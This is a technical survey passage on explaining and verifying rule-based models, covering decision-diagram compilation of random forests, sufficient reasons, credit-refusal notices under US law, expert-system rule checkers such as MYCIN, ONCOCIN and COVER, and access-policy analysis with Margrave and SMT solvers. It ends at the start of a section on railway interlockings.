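Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, merge a forest into one ADD that gives the same answer as the forest for every input. A small forest from Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, is enough to show how this works. It has two numerical inputs, two classes (here A and B) and three trees with one test each:

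- Tree 1 votes A if *x* is below 3, otherwise B.
- Tree 2 votes B if *y* is below 3, otherwise A.
- Tree 3 votes A if *x* is below 5, otherwise B.

The program first turns each tree into an ADD whose end points are vote counts, such as (1, 0) for one vote for A and none for B. It then adds the diagrams by summing their vote counts for each combination of test results. For example, the total is (3, 0) when *x* is below 3 and *y* is 3 or more.

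Next, the program replaces each total with the winning class. It can do this only after adding the last tree, because the winners in separate parts of a forest don't determine the overall winner. Suppose one half of a forest favours A and the other half favours B. If the votes are 2–1 for A and 3–0 for B, B wins overall by 4–2. If they are 3–0 for A and 2–1 for B, A wins by 4–2.

With the tests in the order *x* < 3, *x* < 5, *y* < 3, the diagram now has four tests. One is useless because the merging treats the tests as unrelated yes/no inputs, which leaves a branch for values of *x* that are below 3 but not below 5. In the last step, the program follows each path, keeps a list of the conditions so far, and skips any test whose answer they already imply. This leaves three tests. The answer is A if *x* is below 3 and B if *x* is 5 or more, and in between it depends on *y*.

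In practice, the program removes impossible paths after every addition, because the intermediate diagrams would otherwise grow too large. Gossen and Steffen (2019) write in *Large Random Forests* that the method would hardly get beyond 100 trees without this step. That paper was the first version of the work and aimed only to make forests faster.

The same addition works for anything that outputs votes. Gossen and colleagues use it to let experts draw their own diagrams and add them to a forest's diagram. A hand-written rule with enough weight can then override the learned trees.

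Removing impossible paths makes diagrams harder for auditors to compare, because the result is no longer canonical. In *Forest GUMP*, a paper on a web tool for these methods, Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023) merge the same three trees twice and get two different diagrams, depending on when they remove the impossible paths. The tool therefore can't compare two forests by checking whether their diagrams are identical. Instead, it builds a diagram of their differences, as in the pump example, and removes the impossible paths from that too.

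Forest GUMP can also prove properties of a forest. In one example, it proves that a three-tree forest never classifies a flower as Virginica, one of three iris species, if the petal is shorter than 5.3 cm and narrower than 1.67 cm. Because a forest's output can change only at the thresholds in its tests, the proof covers every measurement in that range, whereas the checks on the collision-avoidance tables covered only grid points.

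### How large the merged diagram gets

Gossen and Steffen tested the method on six public datasets. These are their results for forests of 10,000 trees:

| Dataset | Nodes in forest | Nodes in diagram | Steps per decision, forest | Steps per decision, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | 136,986 | 11 | 43,884 | 3.7 |
| Balance Scale | 2,158,330 | 144 | 80,277 | 8.2 |
| Vote | 988,358 | 1,148 | 69,217 | 8.3 |
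| Iris | 135,952 | 1,267 | 44,044 | 7.0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 5,670,532 | 1,529 | 107,301 | 14.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 5,494,682 | 3,760 | 130,361 | 17.7 |

Each step is a test or a vote reading, so the step counts don't measure running time. A decision that took 130,361 steps in the forest takes about 18 in the diagram, and an auditor could check those by hand. The gain is smaller for small forests. With 100 trees, the Iris forest has 1,312 nodes and its diagram has 722.

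But these datasets suit the method. A diagram's size depends on how many different tests the trees contain and how those tests interact, and in a small dataset the trees soon repeat each other. The Lenses diagram has 11 nodes whether the forest has 100 trees or 10,000. Gossen and Steffen warn that a large number of different tests may make the diagrams grow exponentially.

Later experiments confirmed this. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) lists ADD sizes from the paper by Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen next to the sizes of the logical circuits produced by its own method. No tree in these forests is more than four tests deep.

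| Dataset | Inputs | Trees | Nodes in forest | Nodes in ADD | Nodes in circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 1,802 | 25,125 |
| Banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,996 | 57,066 | 5,887 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 403 | 9,124,186 | 3,836 |
| Twonorm | 20 | 15 | 465 | 9,286,188 | 835 |
| Waveform | 21 | 15 | 465 | 33,892,041 | 2,202 |

The two groups seem to have trained their forests separately, with the same number of trees and the same depth, so small differences between their results mean little. But a forest of 15 shallow trees that would fit on a few sheets of paper becomes a diagram of 34 million nodes. Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen try to reduce the computation needed to build the diagram by attaching each tree to the leaves of the one before and reusing identical parts. Their method is about 13 times faster than building ADDs. They describe the resulting diagrams as only slightly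 larger, though Ji and Darwiche put the average increase at a factor of three.

The circuits stay small because they don't list the possible combinations of votes. For each tree, Ji and Darwiche write a formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. They feed these formulas into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts its inputs in order. When the inputs are true or false, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so every comparator is two logic gates. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees voted for the class. With more than two classes, the method compares them in pairs. No forest in the comparison took more than 7.1 seconds.

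A circuit has no path, though, because a program evaluates it by working through the gates of the whole formula. The record of that evaluation looks more like a neural network's arithmetic than a list of reasons. To compute explanations quickly, Ji and Darwiche have to convert the circuits back into decision graphs, which brings back the size problem. For the 25-tree Wine forest, the graphs for one class have 2.6 million nodes on average and take 53 minutes to build.

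### Diagrams for controllers

The same idea can make control software more readable. A controller chooses an action for each state of a machine, and programs that compute controllers often output them as huge tables, for example in collision avoidance. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) first learn a decision tree that reproduces the table exactly. They then treat each of its tests, such as "temperature at most 19", as one yes/no input of a decision diagram, look for a good order for these inputs and remove contradictory branches. A diagram whose inputs were the bits encoding the temperature would need at least five tests to make the same comparison.

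On 25 controllers, these predicate decision diagrams were on average 77% smaller than bit-level BDDs and 16% smaller than the decision trees. Most of the advantage over trees comes from one controller, for a heating problem with ten rooms, where the tree had 8,648 tests and the diagram had 344. Without that case, the diagrams were on average about 4% smaller than the trees. The diagram was smaller than the tree in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine, by up to 46%. It can be larger because its tests must follow a fixed order, which sometimes adds more tests than sharing branches removes.

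Chakraborty and colleagues treat a smaller diagram as a better explanation, citing Occam's razor, but they did not test whether engineers understand smaller diagrams better. Their last reduction also matters for an audit, because it shrinks the diagram by choosing whatever action is convenient in states that the original table doesn't cover. This is harmless if the machine can never enter those states, but someone has to show that separately, as with the invalid codes in the collision-avoidance diagrams.

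### When a path lists a needless test

Suppose a lender refuses credit if the applicant has a recent default and also has either a low income or high debt. A program tests income, debt and default in that order. Its diagram has three tests:

- If income is low, go to the default test. Otherwise, go to the debt test.
- If debt is high, go to the default test. Otherwise, accept.
- If there is a recent default, refuse. Otherwise, accept.

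An applicant with adequate income, high debt and a recent default gets the path "income not low, debt high, recent default, refuse". The program did make all three tests, and their results are true of the applicant. But high debt and a recent default are enough for refusal whatever the income, and neither is enough alone, so together they form a minimal sufficient reason. The path also includes "income not low", which is a point in the applicant's favour.

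Changing the order of the tests does not fix this. If the program tests debt before income, an applicant with low debt, low income and a default gets a path that includes "debt not high". Any diagram for this policy has to test either debt or income before the other, so some refused applicant will have a needless test on their path.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same fault in decision trees. Needless tests were widespread, both in trees built by different learning programs and in a wide range of trees published by others. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without needless tests, and that for some functions the needless part of a path can be arbitrarily larger than the part that matters. This undermines the usual argument that a decision tree needs no separate explanation.

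However, a program can check whether a condition on the path is needed by dropping it and looking for a route through the tree or diagram that satisfies the rest but ends in a different answer. If there is no such route, the condition was unnecessary. For the applicant above, dropping "income not low" still leaves only routes to refusal, while dropping either of the others opens a route to acceptance. Izza and colleagues report that their algorithms for this take negligible time in practice.

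Forest GUMP also shortens its paths, but by a different criterion. In one example, it turns an Iris forest of 20 trees and 284 nodes into a diagram of 310 nodes. For a flower with a petal 2.4 cm long and 1.8 cm wide, the path to the species Setosa has nine tests. The tool then merges the other two species into "not Setosa", which removes any test needed only to tell them apart and leaves five. Finally, it drops tests that others on the path imply. For example, a petal shorter than 2.45 cm is also shorter than 2.6 cm. The two remaining conditions are that the petal is at least 0.75 cm wide and shorter than 2.45 cm.

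The width condition is a strange reason for calling a flower Setosa, because Setosa has the narrowest petals of the three species. If the forest also classifies flowers with short, even narrower petals as Setosa, as one would expect, then petal length alone is sufficient. The width condition remains in the explanation because the length condition doesn't imply it. Likewise, "income not low" would remain in the credit example because neither debt nor default implies anything about income. Murtovi and colleagues call the result a minimal explanation, but in these cases it is not a minimal sufficient reason.

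They also found that changing only the random seed used for training could change the merged diagram's size from 138 nodes to 519. The larger diagrams did not necessarily predict better. Two forests trained on the same data can therefore classify a flower the same way while their diagrams give quite different paths for it.

### One decision can have hundreds of reasons

A decision can have more than one minimal sufficient reason. Consider a second applicant with low income, high debt and a recent default. Low income and default together are sufficient for refusal, and so are high debt and default. The diagram tests income first, so its path gives only the first reason and leaves out debt. The path is a minimal sufficient reason, but an applicant who relied on it might find a better-paid job and then be refused again because of the debt.

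Ji and Darwiche counted the minimal sufficient reasons for their forests' decisions. Decisions had exactly one on average for the Iris dataset, and fewer than ten on average for most of the others. But decisions about Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements with 34 inputs, had 761 on average, from a forest of only 16 trees. All of these reasons are correct, and logic alone gives no basis for choosing which one to show an auditor.

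They also computed the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip a decision. The average was below two for every dataset. This count ignores how far each input has to move, and a decision that flips when income doubles is not necessarily fragile. For the first credit applicant the number is one, since either lower debt or a clean record would lead to acceptance. For the second it is also one, but clearing the default is the only single change that would work. Otherwise, this applicant would have to change both income and debt.

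### Which questions are easy for which model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for different models with yes/no inputs. Its diagrams are free BDDs, in which no path tests the same input twice but different paths may test inputs in different orders. Ordinary BDDs with a fixed order are a special case. The paper also covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold, as a traditional credit scorecard does.

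| Question | Free BDD | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of input changes that flips the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

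"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

To find the fewest changes to an applicant's answers that would alter a diagram's decision, a program works upwards from the end points. At each test, it counts the changes needed if the applicant's answer stays the same and if it is flipped, including the flip itself, and keeps the lower number. This works because no path tests an input twice, so no change is counted twice. In a linear model, the program flips the inputs with the greatest effect first. In a multilayer network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so a program may have to try a great many combinations.

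Counting the inputs that lead to yes is just as simple in a diagram. Each test divides the possible inputs in half, so the share that leads to yes is the average of the shares below its two branches. If the credit applicant has a default and nothing else is known, three of the four combinations of income and debt lead to refusal. An auditor could use such counts to see how much of the input space a rule affects. Linear models have no easy exact method for this, because so many different sets of weights can add up to the threshold.

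Diagrams lose their advantage when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. The quick method for removing needless conditions finds a reason from which nothing more can be dropped, but that isn't always the shortest one. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a fraud conviction, and also anyone with both a default and high debt. For an applicant with all three, a program that drops the fraud conviction first ends up with "default and high debt". If it drops the default first, it ends up with the fraud conviction alone. With many inputs, there are too many orders to try. A linear model avoids the problem because the program can keep the inputs that contribute most to the decision until the others can no longer reverse it.

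For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard, because it requires showing that no setting of the remaining inputs changes the output. Finding the smallest reason also requires searching through candidate reasons, which puts the problem in the still harder class $\Sigma_2^p$.

These results favour diagrams over networks on all three questions, but they measure running time relative to the size of the model, so an algorithm that is fast for its input size may still be slow on the Waveform diagram's 34 million nodes. The results also describe the worst case. According to Ji and Darwiche, methods that pass a forest directly to a solver can handle more trees than any method that compiles it first, though they usually produce one explanation at a time. Compiling makes sense when there are many decisions to explain. *Compilation-based explainability of tree ensembles*, a thesis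 from TU Dortmund, reports that compiled models can produce explanations several orders of magnitude faster than solver-based methods.

### What a refused applicant in the United States must be told

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement must indicate the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered and must include every principal one, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

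A raw path is a poor basis for such a notice. The first applicant had adequate income, but the notice would list income, debt and default. Because it doesn't have to state whether a factor counted for or against the applicant, the applicant would naturally conclude that their income was too low. The second applicant's path would leave out debt, but if the program tested debt first, the same policy would leave out income instead. A lender could truthfully say that the program never considered the second applicant's debt, but it would be odd for an applicant's legal reasons to depend on the order a programmer chose.

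Minimal sufficient reasons do better. For the first applicant, they correctly identify debt and default. For the second, the lender can combine both minimal reasons and list default, income and debt, which is still within four. But this won't work for a forest whose decisions have hundreds of minimal reasons, because the law requires the principal ones and a sufficient reason doesn't rank the factors in it. A forest's reasons can also be hard to put into words. One of Gossen and Steffen's flower explanations requires a petal width between 1.45 and 1.65 cm. A credit forest could similarly refuse someone because their income lies between two thresholds, while accepting people who earn less. That would be a valuable finding for an auditor, though a lender would probably not want to put it in a notice.

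Lenders that use neural networks usually explain decisions with attribution methods, which give each input a share of the responsibility for the output. SHAP, one of the best known, is based on Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the average output, adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, and measures how much each changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which they could be added. Suppose all eight combinations in the credit example are equally common, so that the lender refuses three in eight. For the first applicant, the default then gets a share of 0.42, debt 0.29 and income −0.08. This is a good basis for a notice, because it ranks the factors and shows that income counted in the applicant's favour.

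However, the ranking depends on the comparison group. With the same policy and applicant, debt gets 0.65 and the default only 0.07 if nine in ten people in the group have defaulted, one in ten has high debt and half have low incomes. This does not rule out such methods in law, since the commentary accepts comparisons with the average score of either all applicants or those who only just passed. A greater difficulty with networks is accuracy. Three inputs require eight averages, but with hundreds of inputs a program usually has to estimate them. Murtovi and colleagues point out that explanations from SHAP and from LIME, a similar method, may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. A lender could send a plausible notice that names the wrong factors and have no easy way to detect the error.

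In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and in November 2025 it proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on indirect discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but not to its rules on reasons for refusal. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so in 2026 it does not depend on whether a particular circular remains in force. Neither the Act nor the regulation prescribes a type of model, and a lender with a decision diagram has to choose the principal reasons just as one with a network does.

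## Checking large rule bases: from medical expert systems to access policies

A notice to a credit applicant explains one decision, but someone also has to check the whole set of rules behind such decisions, including rules that no applicant has triggered yet. This work grows faster than the number of rules. Builders of medical expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge as rules, faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Companies that use rules to decide who may open which file now face it on a much larger scale.

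### MYCIN's explanations and its blind test

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. The program started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, searched for rules that could achieve it, and prompted the physician for missing facts. The physician could type WHY in reply to a question, or HOW to ask how the program had reached an earlier conclusion.

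*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays its rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a weight of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the rule that would use this family to identify the organism. When the physician types HOW to see the evidence, the program cites rule 27 for the organism's use of oxygen and the physician's own answer to question 11 for the stain.

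MYCIN could do this because it stored a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and the condition on which each unsuccessful rule had failed. It could also use the tree to explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which can't be done from a list of fired rules. But it could not justify the rules themselves. Nothing in the tree justified the weight of 0.8, and the rule that recommended carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside did not include the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other.

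In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the quality of MYCIN's advice by collecting ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

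| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty physician 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty physician 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty physician 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
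| Faculty physician 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty physician 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best physician by two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to conclude that it did about as well as the specialists. Even the highest scores were low, which shows how little the specialists agreed with each other. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many evaluators wanted two drugs.

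The evaluators saw only prescriptions, so the same test would work as well for a neural network. It also covered only ten patients. MYCIN's developers had tried the program on several hundred other cases, but most combinations of symptoms and test results remained untried.

### Five kinds of fault

A program can look for some faults without any patients at all. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a checker that they first published in 1982. They built it for ONCOCIN, a rule-based system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. The pump controller's vocabulary is enough to illustrate the faults:

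- Conflict: two rules can succeed in the same situation with incompatible results. "If alarm and s1-bad, then warn" conflicts with "if alarm and s2-good, then shut" when sensor 1 is bad and sensor 2 is good.
- Redundancy: two rules succeed in the same situation with the same result, such as "if s1-good and s2-good, then confirmed" and "if s2-good and s1-good, then confirmed".
- Subsumption: two rules have the same result, but one has extra conditions. "If manual, then shut" subsumes "if manual and high, then shut".
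- Missing rule: no rule covers a possible situation. If "if alarm and confirmed, then shut" and "if alarm and s1-bad, then warn" are the only rules for an alarm, nothing happens when only sensor 2 is bad.
- Circularity: rules depend on each other in a loop, such as "if alarm, then unsafe" and "if unsafe, then alarm".

The ONCOCIN checker looked for all of these except circularity. CHECK, a similar program built at Lockheed for expert systems, also looked for circularity (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*).

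The ONCOCIN checker first grouped rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of the drug Cytoxan in one drug combination. For each group, it then made a table with a row for every combination of the conditions in those rules. The Cytoxan table had eight rows because its rules depended on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the blood counts were normal, whether this was the first treatment cycle, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. In the published example, two rules gave the same dose in one row, two gave different doses in another, and two rows had no rule.

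A table with a row for every combination of conditions doubles in length with each added yes/no condition, so twenty conditions would need about a million rows. Grouping the rules kept ONCOCIN's tables short, because few conditions affected any one dose.

A flagged row is not necessarily a mistake. The pump's rules R6 and R7 count as redundant when both sensors are bad, but deleting either would leave a gap elsewhere. Redundancy was fairly harmless in ONCOCIN, unless someone edited one copy of a rule but not the other. In MYCIN it could distort the result, because the system combined two supporting weights $x$ and $y$ as $x + y(1-x)$. An accidental duplicate of a rule with weight 0.8 would raise the total to 0.96 without any new evidence. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) points out that a rule may subsume another only because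 its author forgot a condition. Deleting the longer rule would then remove the correct one.

During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The specialists and programmers found its tables much easier to interpret than the individual rules. Someone reading the rules separately has to work out how they interact, even though people can read each rule, as advocates of symbolic AI often stress.

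### Faults that arise through chains

Comparing rules in pairs misses faults that need three or more. DISPLAN, a system for planning patients' care in the British health service, had these rules:

- If the patient is lucid, then mental state is not a problem.
- If the patient is lucid, then the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
- If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, then that category is not a problem.

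The first rule is redundant because the other two together lead to the same conclusion. Comparing the rules in pairs does not reveal this, since the first and second have different conclusions and the first and third have different conditions. The developers introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment later and did not update the older rule.

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal found this case with COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montreal. COVER has three levels of checks. The first, which takes the least computation, detects gaps such as a condition that no input or rule can ever supply, and its work grows in proportion to the number of rules. The second compares rules in pairs, so ten times as many rules can mean a hundred times the work. The third takes the most computation because it follows every chain of rules. If rules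 have $b$ conditions on average and chains are $d$ rules long, there are roughly $b^d$ paths to examine. With three conditions per rule, that is 243 paths for chains of five rules and 59,049 for chains of ten.

In practice the chains were short. On a workstation of the time, the two simpler levels of checking took seconds for all five systems in the study. Following the chains took minutes for most of them and hours for DMS1, Bell Canada's system for diagnosing equipment faults. The number of rules did not predict the time, because the length of the chains and the number of conditions mattered more.

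Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, later summarised the anomalies found in four of the systems:

| System | Purpose | Size (rules and similar objects) | Redundancy | Conflict or circularity | Missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults in a NASA manoeuvring unit | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | Choosing adhesive tape | 230 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Planning patients' care | 405 | 5 | 44 | 17 |
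| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults in Bell Canada's equipment | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

DISPLAN had 66 anomalies and DMS1 had 17, although DMS1 was more than twice as large. Preece and Shinghal suggest that rules with variables, like the third rule above, give the people writing them more chances to make mistakes, and only DISPLAN used such rules extensively.

Many of the anomalies were real errors, even though the developers had tested all these systems and delivered them to users. One NASA rule was meant to detect a failure of the unit's automatic attitude hold. It could never fire, because it required the hold to be off and a gyroscope to be on, which could never happen together. Its author should have required the hold to be on. An inference trace could hardly have exposed this error, because a trace lists only the rules that fired.

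Other reports were false alarms. In DMS1, a short rule subsumed a longer one, but this caused no error because the system tried rules in the order they appeared and the longer one came first. Still, anyone who read the short rule alone would have misunderstood when it applied. COVER also reported that DMS1 lacked a rule for the case in which the technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown. The table evidently leaves out some false alarms of this kind.

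COVER searches for missing rules only among conditions that already appear together in rules or chains, because trying all combinations would take too long. If it finds no missing rules, the rule base may still be incomplete. COVER also can't handle rules with numerical weights, such as MYCIN's.

### XCON: when half the rules change every year

Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON, originally called R1, to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. It went into use in 1980 with fewer than a thousand rules. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed each year, and that it was becoming harder to change.

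A set of 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs. A computer can compare them all, and after an edit it only needs to compare the changed rule with the other 6,199. Deciding how the edit affects the system's behaviour is harder. At XCON's rate of change, engineers would have to do this about twelve times per working day.

XCON's programming language, OPS5, made this worse. Several rules may be ready to fire at once, and the interpreter chooses between them partly by how recent their facts are and how specific their conditions are. The effect of a rule therefore depends on which others compete with it. Preece says in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that checkers like COVER are not very effective for such systems because they treat rules as plain logical statements. Digital's engineers eventually developed a method for rewriting XCON to make the order of its steps explicit.

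### Margrave: listing everything an edit changes

Access policies are better suited to exhaustive checking. They are sets of rules that permit or deny requests, such as a student's request to view a grade, and they usually don't need long chains of rules. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that compiles such a policy into an ADD. The diagram has one yes/no input for each role, action and kind of data, and its main end points are "permit", "deny" and "not applicable" (when no rule covers the request). The policy specifies which rule takes precedence when rules disagree, and Margrave builds that choice into the diagram.

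In one example, a university lets faculty assign and view both internal and external grades, and lets students receive external ones. The policy assumes that nobody is both faculty and student and that each request has one action and one kind of grade. An administrator then adds teaching assistants and mistakenly gives them all the rights of faculty, when they should be able to assign and view only internal grades.

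There are now eight yes/no inputs (three roles, two kinds of grade and three actions), which have 256 combinations. Only 36 of these satisfy the assumptions. Margrave combines the old and new diagrams into one whose end points are pairs of outcomes, such as "not applicable before, permit now". Every changed request comes from a teaching assistant who is not also faculty:

| Request by a teaching assistant | Old policy | Faulty edit | Intended edit |
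|---|---|---|---|
| Assign internal grades | not applicable | permit | permit |
| View internal grades | not applicable | permit | permit |
| Assign external grades | not applicable | permit | not applicable |
| View external grades | not applicable | permit | not applicable |

Each row covers two requests, one where the assistant is also a student and one where they are not, so the faulty edit changes eight outcomes. Four of them involve external grades, which the edit should not have affected. An administrator can notice this without having written a formal requirement, but someone still has to read the list.

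Margrave can also check a policy directly against a requirement, using the same emptiness test that Boniol and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance tables. The faulty edit violates the requirement that no student can assign external grades, and the only counterexample is a student who is also a teaching assistant.

Fisler and colleagues then tried Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes/no inputs and so about $10^{15}$ combinations, far too many for a table like ONCOCIN's. The diagram had 1,268 nodes, or 817 once the assumptions had removed some combinations, and took about two seconds to build on an ordinary computer of the time. Checking each of twelve requirements was too quick for the millisecond clock to measure reliably, and comparing two versions of the policy took 2 milliseconds. Some checks failed. Some of these failures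 came from how the researchers had modelled the policy, but others seemed to reveal real faults in the software.

This is the best case for decision diagrams so far, because reviewers can see everything a change will do before it is applied. No equally convenient check exists for a neural network with 50 inputs. Retraining can alter every weight, and to find out whether two versions ever disagree, an engineer would need a solver like Reluplex, which took hours on some properties of the small collision-avoidance networks.

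Margrave lists the requests whose decisions changed but not the policy lines responsible, which matter for an audit. Fisler and colleagues left identifying those lines for future work. An auditor can find them with inference traces, by running a changed request through both versions of the policy and comparing the rules that fired.

### Why industrial checkers use solvers

In 2005, decision diagrams were clearly faster than the solver-based alternative Fisler and colleagues tried. They wrote the conference policy in Alloy, a modelling tool that passes problems to a SAT solver, but the analysis ran out of memory on less than a third of the rules. They attributed this partly to the extra variables Alloy needed for people, roles and individual rules.

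But Margrave's diagrams treat each role or kind of data as a mere label. Suppose one rule in a cloud policy permits access to every file whose name begins with "reports/", and another denies access to every file whose name ends in "-draft". There are infinitely many such names, so a diagram can't have an input for each. It could have one input for each pattern, but it would then treat the patterns as unrelated. Somebody would have to add by hand the fact that a name beginning with "reports/2026" also begins with "reports/", much as programs that merge random forests have to remove impossible paths. Fisler and colleagues expected that representing such data explicitly would make the diagrams grow enormously.

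An SMT solver has built-in procedures for text and numbers, so it can work with such patterns directly. To find out whether a new policy permits anything that the old one did not, a program asks the solver for a request $r$ that satisfies

$$P_{\text{new}}(r) \wedge \neg P_{\text{old}}(r).$$

If no such request exists, the edit has granted no new access. This is the same emptiness test used on a decision diagram, but over an unlimited set of requests.

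The later version of Margrave uses first-order logic instead of decision diagrams. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* list "value expressiveness over speed" as one of its principles. In an example from the Racket documentation, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, two conference policies disagree about whether a reviewer may read an assigned paper despite a conflict of interest with it. Each policy's decision depends on how a particular person is related to a particular paper, and the older diagrams would have needed separate inputs for every pair of person and paper.

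Amazon's cloud business checks its customers' access policies with an SMT-based tool called Zelkova, for instance to warn them if a policy would open their data to the public. In 2022, Neha Rungta of Amazon reported a billion solver queries a day. Use has probably grown since then. In 2025, the company released open-source tools that use a solver to analyse policies written in Cedar, its newer policy language.

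A solver normally returns one example of a difference at a time, whereas a diagram contains all of them. The solver may also run out of time on a hard query. For a policy with a few dozen fixed roles and actions, a diagram may still be the better choice.

### What a clean report proves

If a complete check finds nothing, no two rules conflict and every case has an answer, for the inputs that the check covered. Someone has to decide which inputs to cover. Margrave's first test of the university policy failed because the policy language lets a single request contain several actions, so a student could ask to receive a grade and assign one at the same time. The researchers fixed this by assuming one action per request, so the proof holds only if the surrounding software rejects requests with more than one.

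They also assumed that nobody is both faculty and student. Later they added a role for family members of faculty, who may take courses and receive grades, and Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive external grades. It could find this case only because the policy's inputs allowed one person to be both faculty and a family member of faculty. If the researchers had ruled out that combination from the start, Margrave would have reported no problem even though the policy still had one.

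A checker also cannot verify that a rule's content is right. One ONCOCIN rule sets a dose of 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. If someone had typed 2,500, the table would have had the same rows and the same number of gaps, and a conflict would have appeared only if another rule of equal rank covered the same row. Finding such an error takes a specialist or a test on patients' records, and the MYCIN study suggests that specialists may not agree. Errors of this kind also turn up in hospital rules long after the rules enter use.

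Some researchers have planted faults in rule bases to measure how many a checker finds. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, reviews these experiments:

- In a system with 41 rules, a checker that only compared pairs found between 19% and 38% of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them. Testing against the system's intended functions found 62% to 92%, but the system was small enough to test exhaustively.
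- In two systems for nuclear power, people using an improved version of COVER found 59% of the faults. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many as groups that inspected the rules by hand, and took 18% less time.
- In three altered versions of an aerospace system with 207 rules, two checkers and a program that generated test cases together found at least 61% of the faults in each version. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults turned up with more than one tool.

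These experiments are few and rather old, and their results depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant. Still, they suggest that using a checker is much better than reading the rules to find faults, and that it should supplement testing rather than replace it.

All these tools also check each case separately. A set of rules can give an acceptable answer to every request and still allow a dangerous sequence of requests. This is a serious concern for systems whose state changes over time, such as railway signals.

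## Railway signalling: proving rules safe over every sequence of events

A railway interlocking controls signals and points, the movable rails where a track divides. It lets a train proceed only when its path is clear and locked. Older interlockings did this with levers or electrical relays, and newer ones run similar logic on computers. In Europe, interlockings have to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels in the railway software standard EN 50128. Safety authorities have approved interlockings at this level for decades, so these systems are among the most trusted rule-based systems in use.

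### Setting a route

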